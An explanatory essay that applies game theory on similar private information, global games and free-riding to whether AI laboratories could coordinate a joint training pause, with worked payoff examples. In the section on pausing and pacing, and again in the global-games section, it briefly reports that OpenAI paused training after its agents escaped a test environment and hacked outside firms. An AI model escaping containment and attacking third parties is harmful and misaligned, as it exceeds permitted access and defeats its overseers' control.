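# Does similar private information among AI laboratories help or hinder a joint pause?

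## The decision the laboratories face

A joint pause is a decision by several AI laboratories to hold back a risky training run at the same time. A laboratory, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability, and a training run is the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. Each lab judges the danger of a run partly from evidence that only its own staff have seen. If the labs' private evidence is similar, this helps a joint pause when nearly every lab has to join for it to work, but it can hinder one when a few labs would be enough. This result comes from *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026), which was written with protests, committee votes and public goods in mind, so applying it to AI labs takes some care.

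The question became practical in 2026. In June, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* raised the prospect of a slowdown that other frontier developers would verifiably join. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support work on the tools for such a slowdown. On September 12, within a nine-hour span, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

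### What each lab has to weigh

In a hypothetical case, four labs are each about to start a large training run. Each lab's safety team has its own evidence about whether the run is dangerous, such as test results from the previous model, odd behavior in internal use, and near misses that never reached the press. This evidence is the lab's signal. In the simplest version, the signal is either alarm or no alarm. It is fallible, so a lab may get an alarm before a safe run or no alarm before a dangerous one.

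A lab that holds back loses time to its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial", given that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

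Each lab that pauses bears its own losses, while every lab benefits from a successful pause, including any that kept training. The pause succeeds only if the number of labs that join reaches a threshold. That threshold could be two out of four, if half the labs pausing would give outsiders time to build defenses, or it could be all four. Anthropic put it high, saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, and that one lab stopping alone would mainly change who is in front.

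The model assumes that each lab makes this choice separately. This is plausible because antitrust law might prevent competitors from coordinating a pause, as Felstead (2026) pointed out, and an agreement would be hard to police, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

Suppose a run is in fact dangerous, a successful pause is worth 10 to each lab, and holding back subtracts 3 from a lab's payoff. The numbers are invented, but the payoffs have the same structure as those of the game in an earlier draft of *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024).

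| One lab's payoff if the run is dangerous | Other labs are two or more short of the threshold | Other labs are exactly one short | Other labs reach the threshold by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds back | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| It carries on | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gain from holding back | −3 | 7 | −3 |

If the run is safe, holding back costs 3 in every column and brings nothing. (The table leaves out something that matters in a race, the lead a lab might win by training on while the rest stand still.)

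A lab gains by holding back only when the others are exactly one short of the number a pause needs. A lab in that position is pivotal, because its own choice decides whether the pause succeeds. If too few others hold back, it gives up its six weeks and no pause follows. If enough others already hold back, it could have free-ridden, that is, benefited from the pause while leaving the others to hold back. The loss is 3 in both cases, so believing that the others will probably hold back can be a reason to join or a reason not to, depending on how many labs are needed.

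### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the others

A lab doesn't know which column it is in, and it doesn't know whether the run is dangerous either. Economists call doubt about the danger itself fundamental uncertainty. Doubt about what the others have seen and will do is strategic uncertainty. Both enter the decision, and they multiply. A lab should hold back when

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \times \Pr(\text{pivotal, if dangerous}) \times 10 \;\geq\; 3,$$

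with both probabilities worked out in the light of its own signal. A lab that puts the danger at 60 percent will hold back only if it also thinks there is at least an even chance that its choice would be decisive. At 90 percent the bar falls to one in three. Even a lab that is certain of the danger needs a 30 percent chance of being pivotal. So a safety team can win the argument inside its company about whether the run is dangerous and still lose the argument about whether to pause.

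An alarm raises the lab's estimate of the danger. It is also evidence of what the other labs' tests have found, and therefore of what those labs will do. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the labs' information is.

### Coordination problems and free-rider problems

Economists predict what the labs will do by looking for an equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one for each lab, in which no lab would gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. Each plan states what the lab does after an alarm and what it does without one. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and one game can have several equilibria.

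Suppose all four labs know the run is dangerous and are unsure only about what the others will do. If the pause works only when all four hold back, there are two equilibria in which no lab chooses at random. Either all hold back and get 7 each, or none does and each gets 0. Every lab prefers the joint pause, and none has a reason to cheat if the rest comply. The labs therefore face a coordination problem, because each needs to be confident that the others will comply. A bank run poses the same problem, and *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) works through a small example. Two depositors hold money in a bank of middling health. A depositor who leaves the money there earns ½ if the other does too and loses ½ if the other withdraws. Withdrawing earns 0, so neither depositor gains by withdrawing if the other stays.

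If two labs are enough for a successful pause, all four holding back is no longer an equilibrium, because any one of them could resume training, keep the benefit and avoid losing 3. In the equilibria with a successful pause, exactly two labs hold back and get 7 each, while the other two carry on and get 10 each. Every lab would rather be one of those that carry on, which creates a free-rider problem. The coordination problem also remains, because a lab that holds back alone still gets −3, so no pause is an equilibrium too. The coordination problem disappears only when one lab holding back is enough.

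A pledge of the form "I will if enough others do" would solve part of this problem. The usual models, including the one in Nöldeke and Peña's *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, assume that contributions are non-refundable, and a lab that pauses can't recover the lost weeks of training. If no lab had to stop until enough had signed, the pledge would remove the −3 for joining too small a group, but not the 10 for staying out of a group that is already big enough.

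Press accounts have tended to describe a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as safer if they all slow down together, while any that slows alone risks defeat. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do, so the 7 in the bottom row of the table would have to be negative. If the labs do face a prisoner's dilemma, the similarity of their information doesn't matter, because no belief about the others could induce a lab to stop. Similarity matters only if some lab would hold back on finding that its own decision was pivotal.

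The evidence on whether the laboratories face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma is mixed, and much of it consists of statements rather than actions. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is what a lab in a coordination problem would say. But in the same essay it warned of an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly, because whoever continues could inherit the lead, and that sounds much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

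### Accurate, similar and public information

The labs' information could become more accurate, more similar, or public. These changes have different effects, but people often confuse them.

Accuracy is how often one lab's signal is right in each state of the world, regardless of what the other labs see. Suppose a dangerous run sets off an alarm at each lab 70 percent of the time, and two labs' tests are independent. A lab with an alarm then estimates that, if the danger is real, there is a 70 percent chance the other lab has one too. Both labs get an alarm in 49 percent of dangerous runs, and both miss the danger in 9 percent.

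Next, suppose there is an even chance that both labs see the same evidence, perhaps because they use the same outside test, and that otherwise their tests are independent as before. Each lab still catches a dangerous run 70 percent of the time, but a lab with an alarm now puts the chance of an alarm at the other lab at 85 percent. This change increases similarity while holding accuracy fixed, and Basak and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to illustrate their definition. The chance that both labs get an alarm rises to 59.5 percent, and the chance that both miss the danger also rises, to 19.5 percent.

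If the labs' tests stay independent but improve to catch 90 percent of dangerous runs, with no more false alarms than before, a lab with an alarm becomes surer both that the danger is real and that the other lab has an alarm too. Similarity changes only the lab's doubt about the other lab, so studying the effect of similarity requires holding accuracy fixed.

Public information is evidence that every lab has, that every lab knows the others have, and so on. A published incident report, for example, typically shifts both kinds of doubt at once, because each lab learns about the danger and gains a firm basis for guessing what the others have seen. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination mechanisms. A thousand employees could have privately held the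 same opinion without it becoming common knowledge.

Similarity, too, affects the labs' decisions only through what they believe about each other. If two safety teams run the same test without knowing about each other, they have the same evidence, but neither learns anything about what the other will do.

Each lab's decision depends on what it believes about the other lab's reading after seeing its own. Correlation is an adequate way to describe how similar the readings are when the signal is a yes-or-no alarm, but it can mislead when there are three possible readings, such as calm, worrying and grave. The labs' readings can become more correlated overall while a lab with a worrying reading comes to think it more likely that the other lab's reading is calm. In their bank-run example, Basak and colleagues show that this kind of rise in correlation can shrink the largest run that any equilibrium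 allows.

The reason for the short answer is easiest to see at two extremes, which Basak and colleagues discuss for a committee whose members lose something by voting yes. Suppose that each lab holds back exactly when it has an alarm. If all labs must hold back, a lab is pivotal only when every other lab also has an alarm, which is more likely when their information is similar. Similarity makes a lab less likely to be pivotal if one lab holding back is enough, because the lab is then pivotal only when no other lab has an alarm.

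### Two senses of an easy pause

In this literature, an "easy" goal is one with a low threshold, meaning that few labs need to take part for it to succeed. In ordinary speech, an easy pause could also be one that disrupts each lab's work very little. A two-week wait that every lab must observe is easy in that ordinary sense, but it has the highest possible threshold. A year-long halt by any two labs out of four has a low threshold, even though it is much more disruptive for those two. Something close to the short wait already exists. Lotz reported that Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones.

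Lower cost makes holding back more attractive at any threshold. If the cost in the table falls from 3 to 1, the lab that puts the danger at 60 percent needs only a one-in-six chance of being pivotal, instead of one in two. A lower threshold can make a joint pause more or less likely, because fewer labs have to hold back but each has more room to leave it to the others. Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021), in *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, found that for standard distributions of contribution costs, worthwhile projects are *more* likely to succeed when they need more contributors, because the drop in free-riding outweighs the difficulty of needing more of them. Needing fewer contributors makes success more likely only if very large costs are unusually common.

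### Pausing and pacing

Much of what lab leaders asked for in 2026 was pacing, which means slowing without halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm the work. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, while still arguing that the labs should slow down. Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car, as cited in thezvi's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

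The distinction matters because the choice in the table is yes or no, and a lab that trains at two-thirds speed is doing neither. The simplest fix is to consider one training run at a time. A lab either postpones a particular run by a fixed number of weeks or does not, and a slower pace can be treated as a series of such postponements.

Anthropic's six-week delay was a pause, but not a joint one. Its main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to improve its alignment, and a lab can do both alone. OpenAI also acted alone when it paused its training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside firms, as Axios reported. A lab that pauses to fix its own problems gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do, so it has little need to guess what private information they have. The decision is harder when the dangers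 are ones that no lab can remove by pausing alone.

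## Theory without free-riding: global games and shared signals

The effect of similar information is easiest to follow when a lab benefits from a pause only if it joins, for example because the labs in the pause share their safety findings only with each other. A lab that didn't join would then get 0 instead of 10 when the others reached the threshold. Joining would gain a lab 7 if enough others joined and lose it 3 if too few did. No lab could free-ride, so the more labs it expected to join, the more reason it would have to join too. But if the pause needs at least two labs, the coordination problem remains, because the payoffs alone don't determine whether all of them join or none does.

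Economists have often modeled this problem as a global game, a coordination game in which each player sees the underlying state with a little private noise.

### How a little noise leaves one equilibrium

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the idea. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents its leading example with two investors, but the example works just as well for two labs. Let θ be a lab's gain from a joint pause, which is higher when the run is more dangerous. A lab that pauses alone gets θ − 1.

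| One lab's payoff | The other lab holds back | The other lab carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | θ | θ − 1 |
| It carries on | 0 | 0 |

If θ is above 1, a lab gains by pausing even if the other does not. If θ is below 0, a pause is not worthwhile even if both labs join. In between, each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so two labs that know θ exactly have two equilibria.

Now suppose each lab sees θ with its own error, typically about 0.1, and neither knew anything about θ beforehand. A lab's reading is then its best estimate of both θ and the other lab's reading, which is as likely to be higher as lower.

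A lab with a reading below 0 carries on, whatever it expects of the other. A lab with a reading of exactly 0 therefore sees at least an even chance that the other will carry on, so it expects a payoff of at most −½ from holding back. It carries on too, as does any lab with a reading below about 0.15. Once each lab can count on the other to carry on below 0.15, the same reasoning leads both to carry on below 0.25, then below 0.31, then below 0.36, and so on up to ½. The argument also works from the top down. A lab with a reading above 1 always holds back, which makes holding back the better choice above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down to ½. The only plan left is to hold back above ½ and carry on below it.

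In symbols, if the other lab carries on below a bar k, a lab's own bar is the x that solves

$$x = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The right-hand side is the chance that the other lab's reading is below k. Only a bar of ½ reproduces itself. A smaller error makes the steps shorter but doesn't change where they end.

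Van Damme and Carlsson proved a general version for games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, the players must make the risk-dominant choice. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

In the only equilibrium, neither lab pauses when θ is between 0 and ½, even though both would gain from a joint pause at any θ above 0. A lab with a reading of 0.4 may be almost certain that a joint pause would be worthwhile, and still carry on because it isn't sure enough that the other lab will pause. The labs could solve this by telling each other their readings, but only if they have no reason to exaggerate. Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, add a small payoff that a lab receives whenever the other lab pauses, regardless of its own choice. If that payoff is zero or negative,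 there is an equilibrium in which both labs report honestly and pause whenever a joint pause is worthwhile. If it is even slightly positive, each lab wants to talk the other into pausing, and that equilibrium disappears. A positive payoff seems much more likely for competing labs.

The argument also requires some readings so alarming that a lab would pause alone, because the chain of reasoning starts from those readings. In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning*, Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) study a game in which acting alone is never worthwhile, and the bad equilibrium, in which nobody acts, survives. OpenAI's lone pause after its agents escaped a test environment suggests that such readings exist, at least for dangers that a lab can fix by itself. They may not exist for a danger that no lab can remove alone, in which case private noise wouldn't rule out the equilibrium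 in which nobody pauses.

With more than two players, the result holds only in part. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed that one equilibrium still survives with any number of players and actions, as long as each player always wants to act more when others do. But which equilibrium survives may depend on fine details of the noise. Morris and Shin cite a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on whose information is better. This is a realistic concern for the labs, which differ a good deal in size.

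### When success depends on the share that joins

In a standard version of the game, a very large number of players decide whether to act, and the action succeeds if at least a share 1 − θ of them act. The state θ now measures how easily the action succeeds, so at θ = 0.4 it takes 60 percent of the players. Each player who acts bears a cost c and gets a benefit of 1 if the action succeeds. Because the benefit is scaled to 1, a cost of 3 and a benefit of 10 correspond to c = 0.3.

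In equilibrium, each player acts if its reading is above a cutoff x\*, and the action succeeds if the state is at or above a critical value θ\*. Suppose again that the players had no idea of θ beforehand. At the critical state, the share of players with readings above the cutoff must be exactly enough:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^*-x^*}{\sigma}\right)=1-\theta^*.$$

A player whose reading is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so it must put the chance of success at c:

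$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x^*-\theta^*}{\sigma}\right)=c.$$

The normal curve is symmetric, so the two left-hand sides add up to 1, which gives θ\* = c. An action that costs 0.3 of its benefit succeeds whenever it needs at most 70 percent of the players. At a cost of 0.8, that limit falls to 20 percent. If the players knew θ exactly, success and failure would both be equilibria at any θ between 0 and 1.

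The answer does not depend on the size of the error, because a player learns nothing from its own reading about how it ranks among the others. At the cutoff, it considers every share of acting players from 0 to 1 equally likely. With four labs, a lab at the cutoff would give a one-in-four chance each to none, one, two or all three of the others having higher readings. Morris and Shin point out that a player can find the right action by adopting this belief, without the step-by-step reasoning.

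The best-known application is to speculators deciding whether to sell a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), found that if the speculators all know the state of the economy, attacking and not attacking can both be equilibria. With a little noise in their information, there is only one equilibrium, which depends on the cost of trading and on how much speculative money is in circulation. Having a single equilibrium let economists study how a policy would change the chance of an attack.

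Changing the payoffs in these games can have odd effects. In a debt-pricing example from Morris and Shin's survey, a creditor can take collateral instead of renewing a loan. More valuable collateral protects each creditor against default, but it also makes creditors quicker to pull out, which causes more defaults. When the collateral is worth little, the extra defaults outweigh the added protection.

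### Public signals bring several equilibria back

So far, the labs have had only private evidence. Suppose that the two labs in the first example also read the same published safety report, which puts θ at y with a standard error of τ, while each lab's private error is still σ. Each lab combines the two into one estimate. Morris and Shin show that a plan of holding back above an estimate of κ is an equilibrium if

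$$\kappa=\Phi\big(\sqrt{\gamma}\,(\kappa-y)\big),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}.$$

If γ is at most 2π, about 6.3, this equation has one solution and the game has one equilibrium. If γ is larger, the game has several equilibria for some values of y.

With a private error of 0.1 and a public error of 0.2, γ is about 3.5, so there is one equilibrium. If the public error falls to 0.1, γ rises to about 67. If the public report then puts θ at ½, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs very close to 0, exactly ½ and very close to 1. With the cutoff near 0, the labs hold back whenever they expect a joint pause to be worth anything, which is the best outcome for both. With the cutoff near 1, they hold back only when the danger is almost bad enough to justify pausing alone.

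Both outcomes are possible because the public report makes each lab more confident about what the other believes but doesn't reveal which plan the other is following. With only private evidence, a lab at the cutoff thinks the other lab's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. After an accurate public report, a lab whose own estimate is 0.3 is fairly confident that the other lab's estimate is closer to ½. That is a good reason to hold back if the other lab would hold back at ½, but a good reason to carry on if the other lab would carry on at ½.

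Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public report has more influence than its content justifies. When a lab's private reading has an error of 0.1, the public report has an error of 0.2, and both point to ½, the private reading must rise by about 0.04 to offset a fall of 0.01 in the public report. A rise of 0.0025 would be enough to restore the lab's estimate of θ. The rest of the effect comes from what the report implies about the other lab.

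More accurate private evidence normally pushes toward a single equilibrium, and more accurate public evidence toward several. But when the public evidence is built from private evidence, as stock prices are, better private information also improves the public signal and can therefore bring back multiple equilibria, as Kuhle (2013) notes in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*. The same would apply to a safety report compiled from the labs' own test results.

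### Why correlation is the wrong measure

A public report makes the labs' information more similar, but it also tells each lab something about the danger. Making their signals more correlated while keeping accuracy fixed avoids this second effect. But it can backfire when there are three possible readings, and the bank-run example in Basak and colleagues' *Similarity of Information in Games* shows why.

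They return to the two depositors, who now don't know whether their bank is strong, middling or weak (θ equal to 3/2, ½ or −½). The payoffs are the same as in the two-lab global game above, with staying in place of holding back and running in place of carrying on. Each depositor gets a private reading of strong, middling or weak. The readings are accurate enough that a depositor with a strong reading always stays and one with a weak reading always runs. The outcome therefore also depends on what depositors with a middling reading do. In the largest possible run they run too, which they will do only if they think it likely enough that the other depositor also has a middling or weak reading.

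Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a strong bank always looks strong and a weak bank always looks weak. Middling banks are rare, and a middling bank looks weak to a depositor 30 percent of the time, middling 30 percent and strong 40 percent. A depositor with a middling reading then knows that the bank is middling and prefers to run if the other depositor is more than 50 percent likely to run. If the readings are independent, that chance is 60 percent, so the large run is an equilibrium.

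One way to make the readings more correlated is to make it rarer for one depositor to see a weak bank while the other sees a strong one. Each depositor's own reading must be weak, middling or strong as often as before, so the probability taken from those pairs must move to other pairs. If some of it goes to pairs of one middling and one strong reading, the correlation can rise from 0 to about 0.12 while the chance that both readings are middling falls from 9 percent to 1 percent. A depositor with a middling reading then thinks the other has a 43 percent chance of a weak reading, 3 percent of a middling one and 53 percent of a strong one. The chance that the other runs falls to 47 percent, so the depositor stays and the large run is no longer an equilibrium.

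Correlation rose because extreme disagreements became rarer, even though the depositors whose choice mattered became less likely to agree with each other. Correlation is an average over all pairs of readings, so it didn't reflect this change. Basak and colleagues find the same problem with other standard measures of how closely two variables move together.

### Concentration along the diagonal

Their replacement compares what players believe after seeing their own signals. Take two ways of distributing signals, F and G, in which each player's own signal has the same distribution. F has higher concentration along the diagonal than G if, for every signal s and every different signal s′,

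$$\Pr_F(\text{other sees } s \mid \text{own signal } s)\;\ge\;\Pr_G(\text{other sees } s \mid \text{own signal } s),$$

$$\Pr_F(\text{other sees } s' \mid \text{own signal } s)\;\le\;\Pr_G(\text{other sees } s' \mid \text{own signal } s).$$

So whatever signal a player sees, it must think it at least as likely as before that another player saw the same signal, and no more likely than before that the other saw any particular different signal. The name comes from a square table of the probabilities of each pair of signals, in which matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The shift in the bank example fails this test because, for a depositor with a middling reading, the chance of a match fell from 30 percent to 3 percent.

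Basak and colleagues prove that higher concentration along the diagonal can add symmetric equilibria but never removes one. (An equilibrium is symmetric if all players follow the same plan.) The theorem covers games in which the gain from acting rises linearly with the number of others who act, and in which each player's signal is its own stake in the outcome. Conversely, if a change in information never removes a symmetric equilibrium from any game of this kind, it must have raised concentration along the diagonal.

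The proof starts from an equilibrium in which every lab holds back after certain readings and carries on after the rest. When the labs' information becomes more similar, a lab due to hold back expects more of the others to hold back too, so it has more reason to do so. A lab due to carry on expects fewer others to hold back, so it has more reason to carry on. No lab gains a reason to depart from the plan, so the plan remains an equilibrium.

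A second theorem applies when all the labs share the same state, as they do with danger. It uses a looser measure of similarity, which requires signals to be closer together but not identical, and it covers plans with a cutoff, such as holding back after any reading at least as bad as "worrying". If the labs' signals become more similar in this sense at every level of true danger, every cutoff plan that was an equilibrium remains one.

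Neither theorem quite fits a joint pause, however, because a pause with a threshold doesn't pay off in a straight line. The third lab to join may achieve nothing and the fourth everything. For payoffs of this shape Basak and colleagues need a stronger condition. The average number of other labs with a similar signal must not fall, and neither must the chance of reaching any given number of them. An example in their appendix, which they credit to Meyer and Strulovici, shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Applied to three labs, it compares these patterns of alarms:

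| Number of labs with an alarm | Less similar signals | More similar signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 |
| One | 3/4 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Each lab gets an alarm half the time in both columns. A lab with an alarm puts the chance that a given other lab has one at 1/2 in the left column and 2/3 in the right, so the signals on the right are more concentrated along the diagonal. But the chance it gives to *both* others having an alarm falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the pause needs all three labs, and each lab needs at least a 40 percent chance of success to join, pausing after an alarm is an equilibrium only with the less similar signals.

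This pattern is contrived, and it is hard to think of testing practices that would produce it. When there is some chance that all the labs see the same evidence and their tests are otherwise independent, raising that chance always satisfies the stronger condition. Still, knowing that pairs of labs agree more often isn't enough when a pause needs every lab, because the pause then depends on how often they all agree.

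### Evidence that builds up over time

Labs test repeatedly, which can reverse the effect of similarity even with simple alarms. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, give an example with two investors that carries over to two labs. The run is dangerous or safe with equal probability. Each lab gains 1 if the run is dangerous and both labs hold back. Holding back reduces a lab's payoff by c. Each lab runs two rounds of tests. A test on a dangerous run raises an alarm 80 percent of the time, and a test on a safe run never does, so a single alarm proves the run is dangerous.

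A lab that saw an alarm in only one of the two rounds knows that the run is dangerous, so its only uncertainty is whether the other lab knows too. If the labs' tests are independent, the other lab missed the danger in both rounds with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the tests are correlated within each round, the other lab is less likely to have missed the danger in the round where this lab saw an alarm (10 percent instead of 20), but more likely to have missed it in the round where this lab saw nothing (60 percent instead of 20). The chance that it missed both times is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent, so correlation makes this lab less confident that the other knows.

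That loss of confidence can spread from labs with one alarm to labs with two. If c is between 0.94 and 0.96, a lab with one alarm still pauses when the tests are independent, but not when they are correlated. A lab with two alarms can then expect the other lab to pause only if it also has two alarms. The probability of that is just 81 percent, so the lab doesn't pause either. With correlated tests and c in this range, neither lab ever pauses, even when both have proof of the danger.

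As the number of rounds grows, the gap widens before it closes. The following figures extend the example to other numbers of rounds, showing how likely a lab with exactly one alarm would think it is that the other lab knows of the danger.

| Rounds of testing | Independent tests | Correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 94% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

In a single round, correlation helps, as the earlier theorems suggest. From the second round on, it hurts, because a lab with one alarm has mostly seen tests come back clear and, if the tests are correlated, expects the other lab to have seen the same. Awaya and Krishna prove the general result in terms of common *p*-belief. A danger is commonly *p*-believed if every lab gives it a probability above *p*, every lab gives a probability above *p* to all the labs believing this, and so on. After enough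 rounds, there are always values of *p* for which independent signals can produce such a belief and more correlated ones cannot. Under some extra conditions, this also holds when a single alarm doesn't prove the danger.

The result is consistent with Basak and colleagues, who discuss the same example. Making the signals more similar within each round doesn't necessarily make the labs' whole records more similar, and a lab acts on its whole record. The effect is also small in the example, and it matters only if a lab gives up almost as much by holding back as a successful pause is worth. It disappears if the results are fully public, because each lab then knows exactly what the other has seen.

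Labs can also watch what the others do. In the model of Basu and colleagues, two players repeatedly get independent private signals and see each other's past actions. In some equilibria, the players wait while they gather evidence, then try acting together, and go back to waiting if either of them fails to act. They eventually settle on the right action, however impatient they are. But in other equilibria they never do, so time and evidence don't guarantee coordination.

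### Sharing within groups, and different starting beliefs

Evidence may also reach some labs and not others. Dahleh, Tsitsiklis and Zoumpoulis (2016), in *Coordination with Local Information*, studied global games in which players share signals within groups. They found several equilibria whenever some group shares no signals with outsiders and its members can be ordered so that each sees at least the signals the previous one sees. Two labs that pooled all their test results and shared nothing with the rest would be such a group. They could settle on either caution or carrying on, even if the other labs had only private evidence. The set of equilibria shrinks as information becomes more decentralized.

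If the sharing is imperfect, a lab's estimate of the danger is no longer enough to determine what it should do. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015) let each player see a noisy version of every other player's signal. They proved that no equilibrium exists in which each player compares its best estimate of the state (here, the danger) with a cutoff. Two labs might arrive at the same estimate, one mostly from its own tests and the other mostly from what it heard about others' tests, and they would expect different behavior from the other labs. An equilibrium with a more complicated rule exists if the information is noisy enough.

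All these models assume that the players started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since. The leaders of AI labs have disagreed in public about the danger for years, and new test results may not be the main reason. Kuhle studied players whose starting estimates of the state differ, with a standard deviation of *d*, when everyone knows how widely they differ. In the game where success depends on the share that acts, there is a single equilibrium if

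$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma}\right)^2+d^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4,$$

where τ is now each player's uncertainty about its own starting estimate. If *d* is above 0.4, on a scale where the state matters between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium however good or bad the private signals are. With wide disagreement, most players have already made up their minds, and few are left in the middle who would go along with whatever they expected the rest to do. Kuhle's model has a very large population, so it can only be suggestive for four labs. And the one equilibrium may well be one in which too few players act.

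### Similarity doesn't choose the equilibrium

Basak and colleagues ask whether a regulator who wants to prevent bank runs should make depositors' information more similar. They find that greater similarity can make the largest possible run larger and the smallest possible run smaller, but never does the reverse. A regulator who fears the worst equilibrium should therefore prefer less similar information, and one who expects the best should prefer more.

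The same applies to labs whose readings can be calm, worrying or grave, as long as no lab can free-ride. Suppose every lab would hold back after a grave reading and carry on after a calm one. A lab with a worrying reading might hold back because it expects the others to do so at "worrying", or carry on because it expects them to wait for "grave". If the labs' readings become more similar, a lab with a worrying reading is surer that the others have one too. Holding back is then safer if the labs stop at "worrying", but more pointless if they wait for "grave".

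## Theory with free-riding: why the threshold decides

When a lab can benefit from a pause without joining it, expecting the others to pause is no longer always a reason to pause too. Basak and colleagues work out when more similar information helps and when it hurts with such free-riding in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (*American Economic Review*, April 2026). Their general model is about protests, but they begin with a two-person project.

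### A project for two people

Abe and Bob share a project that is equally likely to be good or mediocre. Each gets a private signal, which is always mediocre if the project is mediocre and sometimes mediocre even if it is good. Someone with a good signal therefore knows that the project is good, but not whether the other person also got a good signal. Each then decides separately whether to work, which lowers his own payoff by c. The project succeeds for certain if both work and with probability q if only one does. Success on a good project is worth 1 to each of them, even to one who did nothing, and a mediocre project is worth nothing.

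Suppose Bob works whenever he has a good signal. Abe has a good signal, and P is the chance that Bob has one too. If Bob works, Abe's effort raises the chance of success from q to 1. If Bob doesn't, it raises the chance from 0 to q. So Abe works if

$$(1-q)\,P + q\,(1-P) \;\ge\; c.$$

Here q serves as the threshold. The project needs both people at q = 0 but only one of them at q = 1.

With a cost of 0.5 and P at 0.4, Abe works only if q is at least 0.5. If the signals become more similar and P rises to 0.6, he works only if q is at most 0.5. Both people switch from working only on easy projects to working only on hard ones, although neither has become better at recognizing a good project.

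The switch is not always immediate. In a numerical example in Basak and colleagues' appendix, the cost is 0.6 and each person recognizes a good project one time in three. Both work if q is at least 0.8 when their signals are independent, and if q is at most 0.4 when their signals are identical. In between, when P is above 0.4 and below 0.6, no value of q leads both to work.

Their figures also give the chance that a good project succeeds. When the project is easy (q = 0.9) and signals are independent, both people work when they can, and a good project succeeds 51 percent of the time. With identical signals, the best equilibrium leaves all the work to one person, and the success rate falls to 30 percent. When the project is hard (q = 0.2), nobody works if signals are independent, so the success rate is zero. Identical signals raise it to 33 percent.

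### Two groups and an uncertain threshold

The general model replaces Abe and Bob with two groups of people who live in different places and want the same thing. Each person decides whether to join a protest against a regime. The payoffs have the same structure as those of the labs. Joining costs c, and a successful protest is worth 1 to everyone if change is worthwhile and 0 if it is not.

Everyone in a group sees the same signal, but the two groups may see different ones. Nobody knows exactly how many people are in either group, and the threshold may be uncertain too. If a person knew the threshold and the size of both groups, they would know for any pair of signals whether they were pivotal. Because they don't know all of these numbers, they can only assign a probability to being pivotal.

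That probability depends on who else joins. Basak and colleagues write Λ<sub>both</sub> for the chance of being pivotal when both groups join, Λ<sub>own</sub> for the chance when only the person's own group joins, and Λ<sub>other</sub> for the chance when only the other group joins. They assume that Λ<sub>other</sub> is never the largest of the three.

Let μ(x) be the probability that change is worthwhile, for someone who has seen signal x. Let π(x) be the probability that the other group has a signal on which it joins, if change is indeed worthwhile. For a plan to be an equilibrium, everyone who joins after signal x must find that

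$$\mu(x)\,\big[\pi(x)\,\Lambda_{\text{both}} + (1-\pi(x))\,\Lambda_{\text{own}}\big] \;\ge\; c,$$

and everyone who stays at home after signal x must find that

$$\mu(x)\,\pi(x)\,\Lambda_{\text{other}} \;\le\; c.$$

When a person stays at home, so does the rest of their group. If the other group also stays at home, one person joining achieves nothing, so the second condition has only one term on the left.

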